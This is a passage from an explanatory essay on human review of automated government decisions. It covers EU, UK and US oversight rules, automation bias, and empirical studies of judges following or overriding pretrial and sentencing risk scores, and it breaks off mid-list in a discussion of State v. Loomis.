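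The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate. In these fields, a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. A government that wants to spare its police the expense of a second reviewer can therefore legislate an exception, although it would have to defend the claim that requiring two reviewers is disproportionate.

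Police who search recorded footage for a particular person have further duties under Article 26. According to the European Commission's summary, they must document each use, submit annual reports and, with some exceptions, obtain authorisation in advance or within 48 hours. The article also forbids them from relying solely on such a search to make a decision with an adverse legal effect. The required records could help a defence lawyer discover that a case began with a face match, if she learns of the search and can get access to them.

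### What applies now

Most of the AI Act's oversight duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly beforehand. Its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that will check compliance.

Duties for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act now begin on 2 December 2027. These uses include law enforcement, according to the National Law Review, and the list also covers systems that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits. In *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery. Articles 14 and 26 follow this timetable, so neither the provider's duty on automation bias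 nor the two-person check is binding yet.

Some public bodies will have even longer. *AI Act update*, a timeline from the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL, gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for certain high-risk systems used by public authorities. That deadline covers systems already on the market before the new duties begin, unless their design changes significantly in the meantime. A benefit agency could therefore keep using an existing fraud-detection system for almost four more years before Article 14 applied to it.

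One related duty does apply. The Act used to require providers and deployers of all AI systems to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. After companies complained about the burden, the European Union weakened this to a duty to take measures that support the development of such understanding. An agency can meet the new duty by offering a course, even if its reviewers still cannot spot a bad output.

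The GDPR and the national laws that implement the police directive continue to apply. These are the rules that matter for a claimant or suspect in 2026, and they leave unclear how much a human reviewer must do before a decision no longer counts as automated.

### The UK's test and the US guidance

The UK tried to define meaningful human involvement in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose replacement for Article 22 of the UK GDPR has been in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

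The same Act relaxed the rule on automated decisions, so organisations may now make significant decisions about people automatically in most circumstances, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. These duties fall on the controller, as they do in the EU.

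A token review therefore has milder consequences in Britain. An EU agency whose reviewers have no real influence may be making a prohibited decision unless a law authorises it. A British agency in the same position will often be acting lawfully if it provides the safeguards. A claimant can still benefit from proving that the review was token, because she then becomes entitled to a real one.

British police are subject to similar rules, but a force may withhold the usual safeguards where necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation. It must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. A suspect might not know that the safeguards were withheld, so the protection depends heavily on the force's own compliance.

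The US has no general federal equivalent to Article 22. Federal agencies instead follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. This resembles SCHUFA because an agency cannot avoid the category just by having an employee sign the decision.

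Under the memorandum, an agency that uses high-impact AI must test it before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the people who operate it. The agency must also provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had one year, until April 2026, to adopt these practices. An agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements, and a later administration can withdraw the memorandum without congressional approval.

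The memorandum binds federal agencies, not state benefit departments or local police, so it would not have applied to Colorado's benefits department or to the Arkansas officials who cut disabled residents' care. People affected by such decisions still depend mainly on constitutional due process and whatever protection their state provides.

### Telling a token review from a real one

Since 2018, EU data protection authorities have had joint guidelines on what counts as human involvement under Article 22. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without influencing the result, the authorities still regard the decision as solely automated, so an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by giving someone a nominal role.

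The Dutch data protection authority took this further in 2025 with guidance on meaningful human intervention. It drew attention to reviewers' working conditions, such as time pressure and unclear screens. A regulator that follows this approach has to look at how the office runs as well as the reviewer's job description.

Suppose an official in one office sees a name, a sum and a "confirm" button. She handles 200 flags in an eight-hour day, which gives her less than two and a half minutes for each, and she needs a supervisor's approval to reject one. In another office, an official handles 20 flags a day, opens the wage records, can call the claimant or the employer, and can cancel a debt herself. Both offices could truthfully report that a trained employee reviews every flag, but only the second office's review has much chance of changing a wrong outcome.

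Organisations sometimes rely on weak evidence of human oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that teams asked about oversight point to an organisation chart and assume it is enough. A chart shows only who is supposed to review an output. A regulator would learn more from records of what reviewers opened, how long they spent, whether they contacted anyone and what happened when they disagreed with the system.

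Even these records need some interpretation. An official may keep a file open for twenty minutes while she answers emails, or recognise within seconds that a flag concerns a man who died before the alleged overpayment. But a review is hard to defend as real if the official could not see the underlying evidence or had no power to act on it, however long she spent.

### Can anyone enforce a duty of awareness?

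The AI Act's express reference to automation bias is harder to apply than these tests. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act makes the provider responsible for awareness of the bias, although the agency using the system has more control over the problem. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the agency decides how many files an official must close and whether anyone will blame her for an error.

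They also fear that providers will assume that notifying users is enough to make them aware. A company could add a paragraph to the manual warning users not to trust the system too much, and claim to have complied. Proving that an official was unaware of her bias is also difficult, since awareness is a state of mind.

Laux and Ruschemeier reply that Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them *effectively*. They therefore read the awareness duty as requiring a provider to check whether its warnings work. They also argue that the agency shares the duty, even though Article 26 does not mention automation bias. They reason that if reviewers must have the necessary training and support, and automation bias is important enough to be named in the Act, the training should cover it. This reading is plausible, but an agency facing a fine would contest it.

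Their reading creates a problem of proof. If oversight has to be effective, automation bias could count as evidence that someone failed in their duty, but a court would first have to establish that the bias occurred. No standard psychological test for automation bias is ready for courtroom use, and researchers still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious bias predicts behaviour. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to use expert review instead, which would depend on the technical documentation and logs that other parts of the AI Act require.

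An expert also needs to know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from research on hiring. Ten women and ten men apply for a job, and the system selects three women and four men for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, and the system's provider has declared anything below 80% unfair. The employer's reviewer may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not use that threshold as its test. If she approves the list, an expert can't tell whether she deferred to the system or made her own defensible judgment.

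Given this objection, enforcement is more feasible in disputes about debts and identity, where documents can often show the right answer, than in disputes about risk scores.

Regulators could avoid part of the problem by enforcing the conditions for review instead of judging the reviewer's state of mind. They can determine whether an official had the evidence, the authority and a manageable number of files without identifying bias in any single decision. But *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests do not easily fit the requirement of effective oversight. An inspector can verify that an override button works, but this doesn't show that officials will use it when they should.

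Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to the current state of research on automation bias. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence on what causes and reduces the bias. The most demanding version would test each oversight arrangement with real users, but they doubt that European lawmakers would impose that expense on every high-risk system. A cheaper option is a checklist approved by psychologists, which could include measures such as lowering workload. Such measures may reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

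The Act also names automation bias but not algorithm aversion, which could make the overcorrection that Laux and Ruschemeier fear more likely. A provider might protect itself by designing a system that encourages reviewers to reject its outputs. Such a design would do well under a standard that measured only how often reviewers override the system, so the standard would also have to measure how many of those overrides were right.

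## The case against relying on a human reviewer

European, British and American rules on human review all assume that a competent person with enough time and authority will catch a system's mistakes. Ben Green, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, including the GDPR, and concluded from the evidence that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask. He also argues that the promise of human oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems and to avoid responsibility for the harm those systems cause.

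### Oversight that people cannot deliver

Green's doubts about reviewers come from experiments, including some he ran with the computer scientist Yiling Chen, in which people struggled to tell good algorithmic advice from bad. He doubts that giving reviewers clearer explanations or better training would be enough, because research had not shown that either reliably helps people catch errors. In a Slate op-ed quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), he and a co-author warned against treating even "meaningful" human involvement as a cure.

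Workload adds to the problem. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports Green's remark that overseers have many cases and tight schedules. He was discussing bans on Gmail accounts, but a benefit official who has to review 200 flags a day is in the same position.

Reviewers do catch some errors. Green acknowledges a study in which staff at a Pennsylvania child-welfare hotline departed from the computer's risk score more often when a technical fault had made it wrong. A reviewer who stops 30 of every 100 wrong demands helps those 30 people a great deal. But if the agency bought the program on the assurance that a person checks every flag, it has misled the public, because the other 70 demands go out with an official's signature.

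### Who takes the blame

The signature also makes the official easy to blame. Green gives the example of Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed poor investigative work rather than the software. He may well have been right about the detective, but he left out the people who had bought the software and decided how detectives would use it.

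*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish 2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash and so protects the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who protects an automated system by taking the blame when it fails, despite having had limited control over it. The paper discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the 2009 crash of an Air France airliner, and the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors later charged the safety driver, whose job was to take over if the car made a mistake, but did not charge Uber.

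A pilot or safety driver may have only seconds to act, while a detective can usually look for an alibi before asking for a warrant. Officials therefore often have more control than the people in Elish's cases, and some deserve the blame they get. But a benefit worker who can't see the wage records and needs permission to reject a flag has little more control than the safety driver. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a paper on the technical and legal design of human oversight, finds that failures are often outside the reviewer's control and urges lawmakers not to scapegoat reviewers.

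*Humans Outside the Loop*, an article on AI and accident law, proposes moving liability to the people who build the system, which would give them a stronger reason to prevent errors. But a company that sold a sound program is not at fault if officials miss errors because the agency gives them two minutes to review each flag, so the agency would have to bear part of the liability.

### Nine jobs for one reviewer

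Lawmakers seldom say what they want the reviewer to do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe a mistake they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker who worries that a program lacks judgment adds a person to supply it and expects the pair to combine the strengths of both. But the pair can have problems that neither had before. Automation bias is one, since an official working alone has no output to defer to.

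The article lists nine roles that a human in the loop may have. For the $3,000 overpayment flag, they would look roughly like this:

| Role | What the reviewer would do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Find errors, unusual circumstances and bias |
| Resilience | Stop the program or take over when it breaks down |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the demand |
| Dignitary | Treat the claimant as a person and not as a database entry |
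| Accountability | Answer for the decision if it is wrong |
| Stand-in | Show that the agency has kept a person involved |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| Warm body | Keep a job that the program would otherwise take |
| Interface | Help the claimant deal with the program |

No official could do a good job of answering for demands, hearing complaints about them, slowing decisions down and spotting patterns of error. If she has to answer for a demand, she has a motive to defend it when the claimant complains, so somebody else should hear the complaint. If her job is to slow decisions down, she will miss her targets in an office that measures her by closed files. She also can't tell from single files that the program is wrongly flagging everyone who worked for a particular employer. Somebody has to look at the results as a whole to notice that, and that person needs the power to switch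 the program off.

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to decide the person's role first and then regulate the whole arrangement of software, staff and organisation, as they already do for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. They cite the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act as a bad example. They take no position on whether a person should be involved at all, partly because, they say, they generally can't agree with each other. A benefit agency that followed their advice might have one official phone claimants, another hear appeals and a technical team monitor the flags. This costs more than a single reviewer, a serious obstacle if the agency automated to save money.

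### Making the agency prove its case first

Green would move the main check from the individual official to the institution. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm would have to:

1. justify using an algorithm for this kind of decision at all;
2. show by empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes works;
3. submit both justifications to the public and obtain democratic approval before adopting the system.

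Under Green's proposal, an agency using overpayment flags would first explain why comparing wage records is a suitable way to find debts, even though the records can differ for innocent reasons. It would then test its reviewers on flags with known answers and publish the results. The agency would have to make its case before anyone is harmed, whereas claimants now usually have to show that a system already in use is harming them.

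Good evidence of how well reviewers catch wrong flags would be hard to produce. Suppose 2% of flags are wrong and the agency tests its reviewers on 1,000 of them. About 20 will be wrong, and if the reviewers catch 14, their success rate is 70%. With only 20 wrong flags, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 48% and 85%. The agency could plant more wrong flags to get a more precise figure, but reviewers who keep finding errors may become more alert than usual.

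Somebody also has to judge the evidence. The agency wants approval and holds the data, and a city council may have nobody who can spot a flawed experiment. Courts are unlikely to spot one either, because they tend to defer to agencies on technical questions. An independent evaluator whom the agency can't dismiss for an unwelcome result would probably be best. Even with sound evidence, voters may not care much about benefit claimants or criminal suspects, and could knowingly approve a system that treats them badly. These people would still need legal rights that a majority can't vote away.

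Green's procedure would not delay an urgent individual case, because the public approves the system rather than each decision. It could delay an agency that needs a new system quickly, for example when false claims surge after a flood. A legislature could allow temporary approval for, say, ninety days and limit the system during that time to steps that officials can undo. A short delay in payment might qualify, though it can be serious for a family without savings. An arrest would not qualify, because officials cannot undo the time a person spends in custody.

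### Coglianese's case for automation

If human reviewers are unreliable, an agency might do better without them. In *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, a 2020 report for a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, Coglianese points out that government already runs on "human algorithms": officials who tire, forget and have prejudices. Because the alternative to a flawed program is also flawed, Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, ask which of the two works better, not whether the program is perfect.

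Coglianese thinks an accurate program would easily pass the *Mathews* test, which Citron wanted to revise. The claimant has $3,000 at stake whether an official or a program decides, and a program usually costs less than hundreds of officials, so the only remaining question is which makes fewer errors. If the program does, Coglianese believes it satisfies due process, and he suggests that due process might eventually require it.

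Coglianese doesn't think accuracy alone should settle the matter. Suppose officials make 500 wrong demands a year, 50 of them against members of an ethnic minority. A program makes only 200, but 150 of those are against the minority, three times as many as before. Coglianese doubts that anyone can sensibly measure such gains and losses in the same units, so he recommends that agencies weigh several factors side by side. He also expects few discrimination suits against such programs to succeed, because claimants will struggle to prove intent. The minority in this example would therefore depend heavily on how the agency weighed their losses.

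Coglianese would let outsiders examine a program's main design choices through advisory committees, peer review, public comments and hearings, much as agencies already do with new regulations. He thinks that when a court asks for reasons, the agency need only describe in general terms how the program works and show that it works as designed. An inspector who fines a company for storing food too warm doesn't have to understand how a thermometer works, as long as hers is accurate.

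A company can check a food inspector's temperature reading with its own thermometer, and the reading doesn't determine how cold the law requires the food to be. Colorado's benefits program, however, did apply legal rules, and a program can work as designed and still apply a wrong rule. To contest her debt, a claimant needs to know which rule and which wages produced it. A general account of the program's accuracy would not include either.

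Coglianese sees no accountability problem when a program merely tells auditors where to look, because any penalty is then based on what the auditor finds. This reasoning holds only if the auditor makes her own finding. If she copies the program's flag into her report, the penalty is based on the program's output.

He supports automating some decisions, not all, and looks for a well-defined goal, a repeated task and plenty of data. Coglianese and Lai want officials to consider case by case whether a program would bring a demonstrable improvement. In *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), they add that agencies must plan for accountability and let the public take part in design and continuing oversight. Colorado's hurried launch would hardly have met these conditions. To meet them, an agency must measure how often its own officials are wrong, which few agencies know.

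Coglianese and Green agree that agencies need evidence before they automate. If the program does better than officials, Coglianese would generally count this as a strong reason to use it, while Green would still ask whether an algorithm should influence the decision and whether the public has agreed. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, concedes that an automated government might be less empathetic even if it were smarter and more accountable.

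### Banning some uses

Some proposals would rule out certain systems however well they perform in tests. San Francisco barred its city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition in 2019, and Green discusses such bans as an alternative to oversight. A ban removes the need to prove what a reviewer was thinking or how carefully she looked. It also prevents an agency from buying a system first and looking for a justification later.

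A ban on a system also blocks its good uses. A face match might identify an injured person who can't speak, or point the police to the real culprit after they have arrested the wrong man. If officials make more mistakes without the system, a ban will lead them to harm more innocent people.

Bans can also end up relying on a human reviewer. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover a system that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Police who want to use a risk score can therefore argue that an officer had already made such an assessment, and a court would have to decide whether the officer had made one or had just followed the score.

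A ban is easiest to defend when a wrong output does serious harm and no reviewer can check it in time. Some crime predictions fit that description much better than a wage comparison does.

### Helping people contest the result

The person who supposedly owes a disputed debt usually knows the most about it. She knows why her January wages look odd, and she has only one file to check. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, a preprint mainly about life choices, criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses a system and neglecting the person being judged. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, emphasise contestability, a person's ability to challenge a decision effectively. They note that it is often a constitutional requirement,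 and that challenges can also reveal faults that affect many other people.

Whether reviewing only the flags people object to protects them better than routine review depends largely on how many object. Suppose a program produces 10,000 flags a year, of which 200 are wrong. Officials spend three minutes on each flag, or 500 hours in total, and catch 20 of the wrong ones. The agency could instead spend those 500 hours on people who object, at an hour each. If 80 of the 200 wrongly flagged people object and officials correct 80% of those errors, 64 people escape a false debt. If only 20 object, officials correct 16 errors at the same rate, fewer than the 20 caught by routine review.

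In general, reviewing objections prevents more errors if

*o* × *d* > *c*

where *o* is the share of wrongly flagged people who object, *d* the share of those cases that officials put right, and *c* the share of wrong flags that routine review would catch. With these figures, the agency should switch if it expects more than one in eight wrongly flagged people to object, provided that no more than 500 people object in total.

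An agency can't assume that people will object to automated decisions, since most of the alleged fathers in Citron's Los Angeles example never responded. Clear notices and free legal help would encourage more people to object, and the agency could suspend collection until it had dealt with the objection. But a suspect can't object to a face match before the police arrest him, so someone has to check the match first.

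Routine review gives officials a chance to notice circumstances the program's designers never considered. Suppose a claimant receives a year's back pay in one month after a dispute with her employer, and the program treats it as her regular monthly wage. An official who reads the file might recognise what happened. If he sees only a name, a sum and a "confirm" button, the agency loses little by removing him. The program could refer unusual cases to a person, but it would miss the ones that look ordinary in its data.

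An agency that gave up routine review could still have officials examine a random sample of files in full, whether or not the claimants had objected. If 2% of flags were wrong, officials would expect to find about ten errors in a sample of 500. If one of them involved back pay, the agency could search its records for similar payments and correct those cases too. A claimant with unique circumstances would probably fall outside the sample, and would then have to contest the debt herself.

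## The case that judges ignore risk scores more than they obey them

Citron and Green both expect officials to accept too much of a computer's output, but some economists and legal scholars think judges in American criminal courts reject too much of it. These judges often receive a risk score when they decide on pretrial release or a sentence, and they keep the final say. On this view, judges often override the scores, the scores change results very little, and many of the overrides make decisions worse. Measures against automation bias would then address the wrong mistake.

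In *Man and Machine* (2026), Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review the research on risk assessment in criminal courts and conclude that it "does not suggest over-reliance". They found that the tools had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, which they think should calm lawyers' fears of automation bias. Their search was not exhaustive, and nearly all the studies are American. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a study of Pennsylvania judges, complains that researchers tend to assume uncritical reliance on these tools without evidence for it.

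Bail is a good subject for such research because courts record whether released defendants returned to court and whether police arrested them again, while a benefit agency may never learn whether a disputed debt was real.

### How well judges predict on their own

Ignoring a risk score does harm only if the score is worth following. The best-known evidence that it could be comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which compared New York City judges' bail decisions with the predictions of an algorithm the researchers had built. The law required the judges to base these decisions only on the defendant's risk before trial, not on other grounds such as punishment.

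Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if the judge had released him. Cases were assigned to judges by chance, so the researchers estimated this by comparing strict and lenient judges. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants and a lenient one releases 85 of 100 similar defendants. The behaviour of the 15 additional defendants released by the lenient judge suggests how people jailed by the strict judge would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

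Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges took their additional detainees from the whole range of risk instead of jailing the riskiest people first. The judges also seemed to give the current charge too much weight. They tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and to treat low-risk people on serious charges as dangerous. In simulations, using the algorithm could cut crime, which here mostly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% with no more crime. Either could be done while reducing racial disparities.

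These are large gains, but no judge in the study saw the algorithm's predictions. The simulation estimates how much good advice might be worth if judges followed it, but doesn't show whether they would. Most of the tools that courts actually use are simple checklists that add up points for things like age and previous convictions, and some predict worse than judges do. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, found that a widely used checklist, the Public Safety Assessment, misclassified more defendants than judges working without it and was needlessly harsh in recommending cash bail. A judge who often overrides such a tool may be right to do so.

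### Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky has assessed defendants' risk with a formula since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*. In June 2011, a new policy required judges to consider the risk level and recommended that they not set money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined the policy's effects. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson attributed the reversal to judges "going back to their prior ways".

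In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied the first two years of the same policy and found a stronger influence than the fading average suggests. She compared low- and moderate-risk cases, for which the policy now recommended leniency, with high-risk cases, for which it did not. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% in the first group. Some of that rise could have come from judges who had never looked at the risk level until the policy required it. Albright estimated that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, she attributed a 30% to 40% rise in lenient decisions in borderline cases to the recommendation alone.

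Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could see without a formula that these defendants were low-risk, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points. Her explanation is that a recommendation lets a judge share the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. If she is right, these judges deferred to the output without trusting it more than their own judgment.

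In July 2002, after a pilot in a few courts, Virginia adopted a risk tool statewide for sentencing nonviolent offenders. The legislature had increased sentences for violent offenders and wanted to free prison beds for them by keeping a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. The tool, built by the state's sentencing commission, was a checklist for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences. If someone scored below a cutoff, the cover sheet sent to the judge had a tick in a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment".

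Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders who scored just below the cutoff, whom the tool recommended for an alternative punishment, with otherwise nearly identical offenders just above it. Those with the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The tool therefore influenced judges, but they gave an alternative punishment to fewer than half of the people it recommended for one, and they seemed to use it less over time. Stevenson and Doleac also compared eligible with ineligible offenders before and after the tool's introduction, and found no overall change in incarceration and no robust evidence of less reoffending.

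One reason is that judges were often lenient towards young defendants with high scores. The checklist gave young people more points because they reoffend more, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider the young less culpable. A judge can think a nineteen-year-old will probably steal again and still consider prison wrong. The risk tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but the rise would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strict adherence would have meant less incarceration overall but heavier sentences for the young. Some overrides were therefore disagreements about the purpose of punishment, which a more accurate score would not have removed.

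Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the maximum recommended sentence, by 50%, 100% or 300%, yet incarceration rates and sentence lengths fell after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from political attack if they were lenient and the person reoffended. Albright gives a similar account of Kentucky. If both are right, judges follow a score more readily when it protects them.

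*Ghosting the Machine* reports that Pennsylvania judges "overwhelmingly ignore" the sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020, and suggests that distrust of the tool isn't the whole reason. Copp, Casey and colleagues (2022) found little sign of shorter detention or more release without money bail after a large county in the southeastern United States adopted a pretrial tool. This was largely because judges often chose something more punitive than the tool recommended.

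A 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues suggests a larger overall effect. It combined 22 observational studies and found that the odds of incarceration after a tool's adoption were 0.63 times their previous level. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this reduction small, but if courts would otherwise have incarcerated half of all defendants, it would lower that share to about 39%. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, which is a better reason for caution than the size of the effect.

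### The randomised trial

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one randomised trial of a risk score in real courtrooms, in Dane County, Wisconsin. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine factors to score the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, and also flags the risk of violence. Judges received the assessment at the first hearing in a randomly chosen subset of cases. Imai, Jiang and colleagues set out the method for analysing the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020).

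The trial covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received the assessment followed its recommendation about 70% of the time. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges with and without the assessment did not differ significantly in how often they were too harsh on people who would not have reoffended or too lenient on people who did. The researchers found the same for men and women and across racial groups.

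The 70% figure is weak evidence of the assessment's influence, because a judge may well have made the same decision without it. A judge who departs from the recommendation may also agree with the score but disagree with her county's policy for turning scores into recommendations. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of how judges respond to explanations of the same tool, describes how local courts, prosecutors and public defenders choose the recommendation for each combination of scores. A defendant with the same scores can therefore get different recommendations in two counties.

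The trial found no significant difference between the two groups, but it could easily have missed a change of two or three percentage points. About 30% of defendants had each of the main outcomes. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of their outcomes would have a margin of error of about 4 points in either direction, which is small enough to rule out a large effect on such an outcome.

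Judges could show automation bias even if the true average effect of risk scores were zero. Suppose that in 1,000 cases, correct scores prevent 40 mistakes and wrong scores cause 40 new ones. The error rate stays the same, but 40 people receive a worse decision because a judge followed a wrong score.

### When overrides make decisions worse

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation. They overrode most recommendations to detain (54%), but only 12% of recommendations to release. Because the tool recommended release far more often, the overall override rate was 18%, so judges followed the tool in most cases.

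The recommendation also influenced judges. The release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the tool switched from recommending release to recommending detention.

To find out whether the overrides were any good, Angelova and colleagues had to separate two reasons for overriding. One judge may simply want to release fewer people than the tool's designers did, while another may disagree about who is risky. They therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

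Δ = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm)

Here *M*(judge) is the share of the judge's released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. *M*(algorithm) is the share who would have done so if the algorithm had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of them (20%) miss court or get arrested. If only 14 of the algorithm's 80 (17.5%) would have missed court or been arrested, Δ is 2.5 percentage points, and the judge's decisions were less accurate than the algorithm's.

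The judge had jailed some of the 80 defendants the algorithm chose, so how they would have behaved if released is unknown. The researchers estimated this from the behaviour of defendants with similar scores who came before other judges, who had released almost all of them. This works because the court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random.

On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than choosing at random. The other 10%, who beat the algorithm, were no more experienced than their colleagues and no more or less lenient, but they were far less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

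The better judges seem to have made good use of facts that the algorithm ignored. The weaker judges had the same reports but gave too much weight to weak signs of risk, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to stronger ones, such as the aggravating factors that pretrial officers had noted. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges ranked demographic factors such as race as more important, while the better judges emphasised mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

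This is the best evidence that overrides can do harm, and it partly supports Green's view that people struggle to tell good advice from bad. But it also shows that some people can, as the defenders of human review hope. A court might want to let only its best judges override the algorithm, but the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify them reliably.

The judges in this city usually decided from the report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. Prosecutors almost never attended, and public defenders contributed little. Judges who hear proper argument might have better reasons for their overrides. The study also compares judges who see a score to the algorithm alone, not to judges who see no score, so it can't show how often a wrong score led a judge to make a worse decision.

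Judges do not necessarily make better decisions when they follow the tool more often. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed. The election gave judges a new reason to fear releasing the wrong person, but no new reason to think the algorithm was accurate.

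### Overrides and race

An average override rate can also hide selective adherence. In an earlier version of her Kentucky study, Albright found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often when the defendant was Black. As a result, the recommendations widened the gap in leniency between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool increased racial disparities across Virginia as a whole, although they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. Disparities did grow in the courts where the tool had the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more likely to be lenient towards a white defendant with a high score than towards a Black defendant with the same score.

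*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research institute RAND, found that racial disparities in detention were smaller among judges who followed the tool more often. When the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges with high rates of following the tool released more than three times as many defendants as those with low rates, with no difference in reoffending.

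These findings can be partly reconciled. If every judge followed every recommendation, people with the same score would be treated alike, which would remove the gap Albright found. But it would not help a Black defendant whose score is higher because police have arrested him more often for the same behaviour. Following the scores more closely therefore reduces disparities only if judges' overrides are more biased than the scores, and that may vary by court.

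### *State v. Loomis* and the written warning

The Wisconsin Supreme Court took the risk of over-reliance seriously in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial tool, rated him high-risk, and the judge cited the rating when sentencing him to prison. Loomis argued that he could not test the score's accuracy because the company kept its method secret.

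The court let the sentence stand. It held that a judge may consider such a score but may not treat it as determinative, which means that the score can't decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. And the report that contains the score must warn the judge in writing that:

- the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores;
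- the scores rest on data about groups, so they cannot single out a particular high-risk person;
- some studies have asked whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
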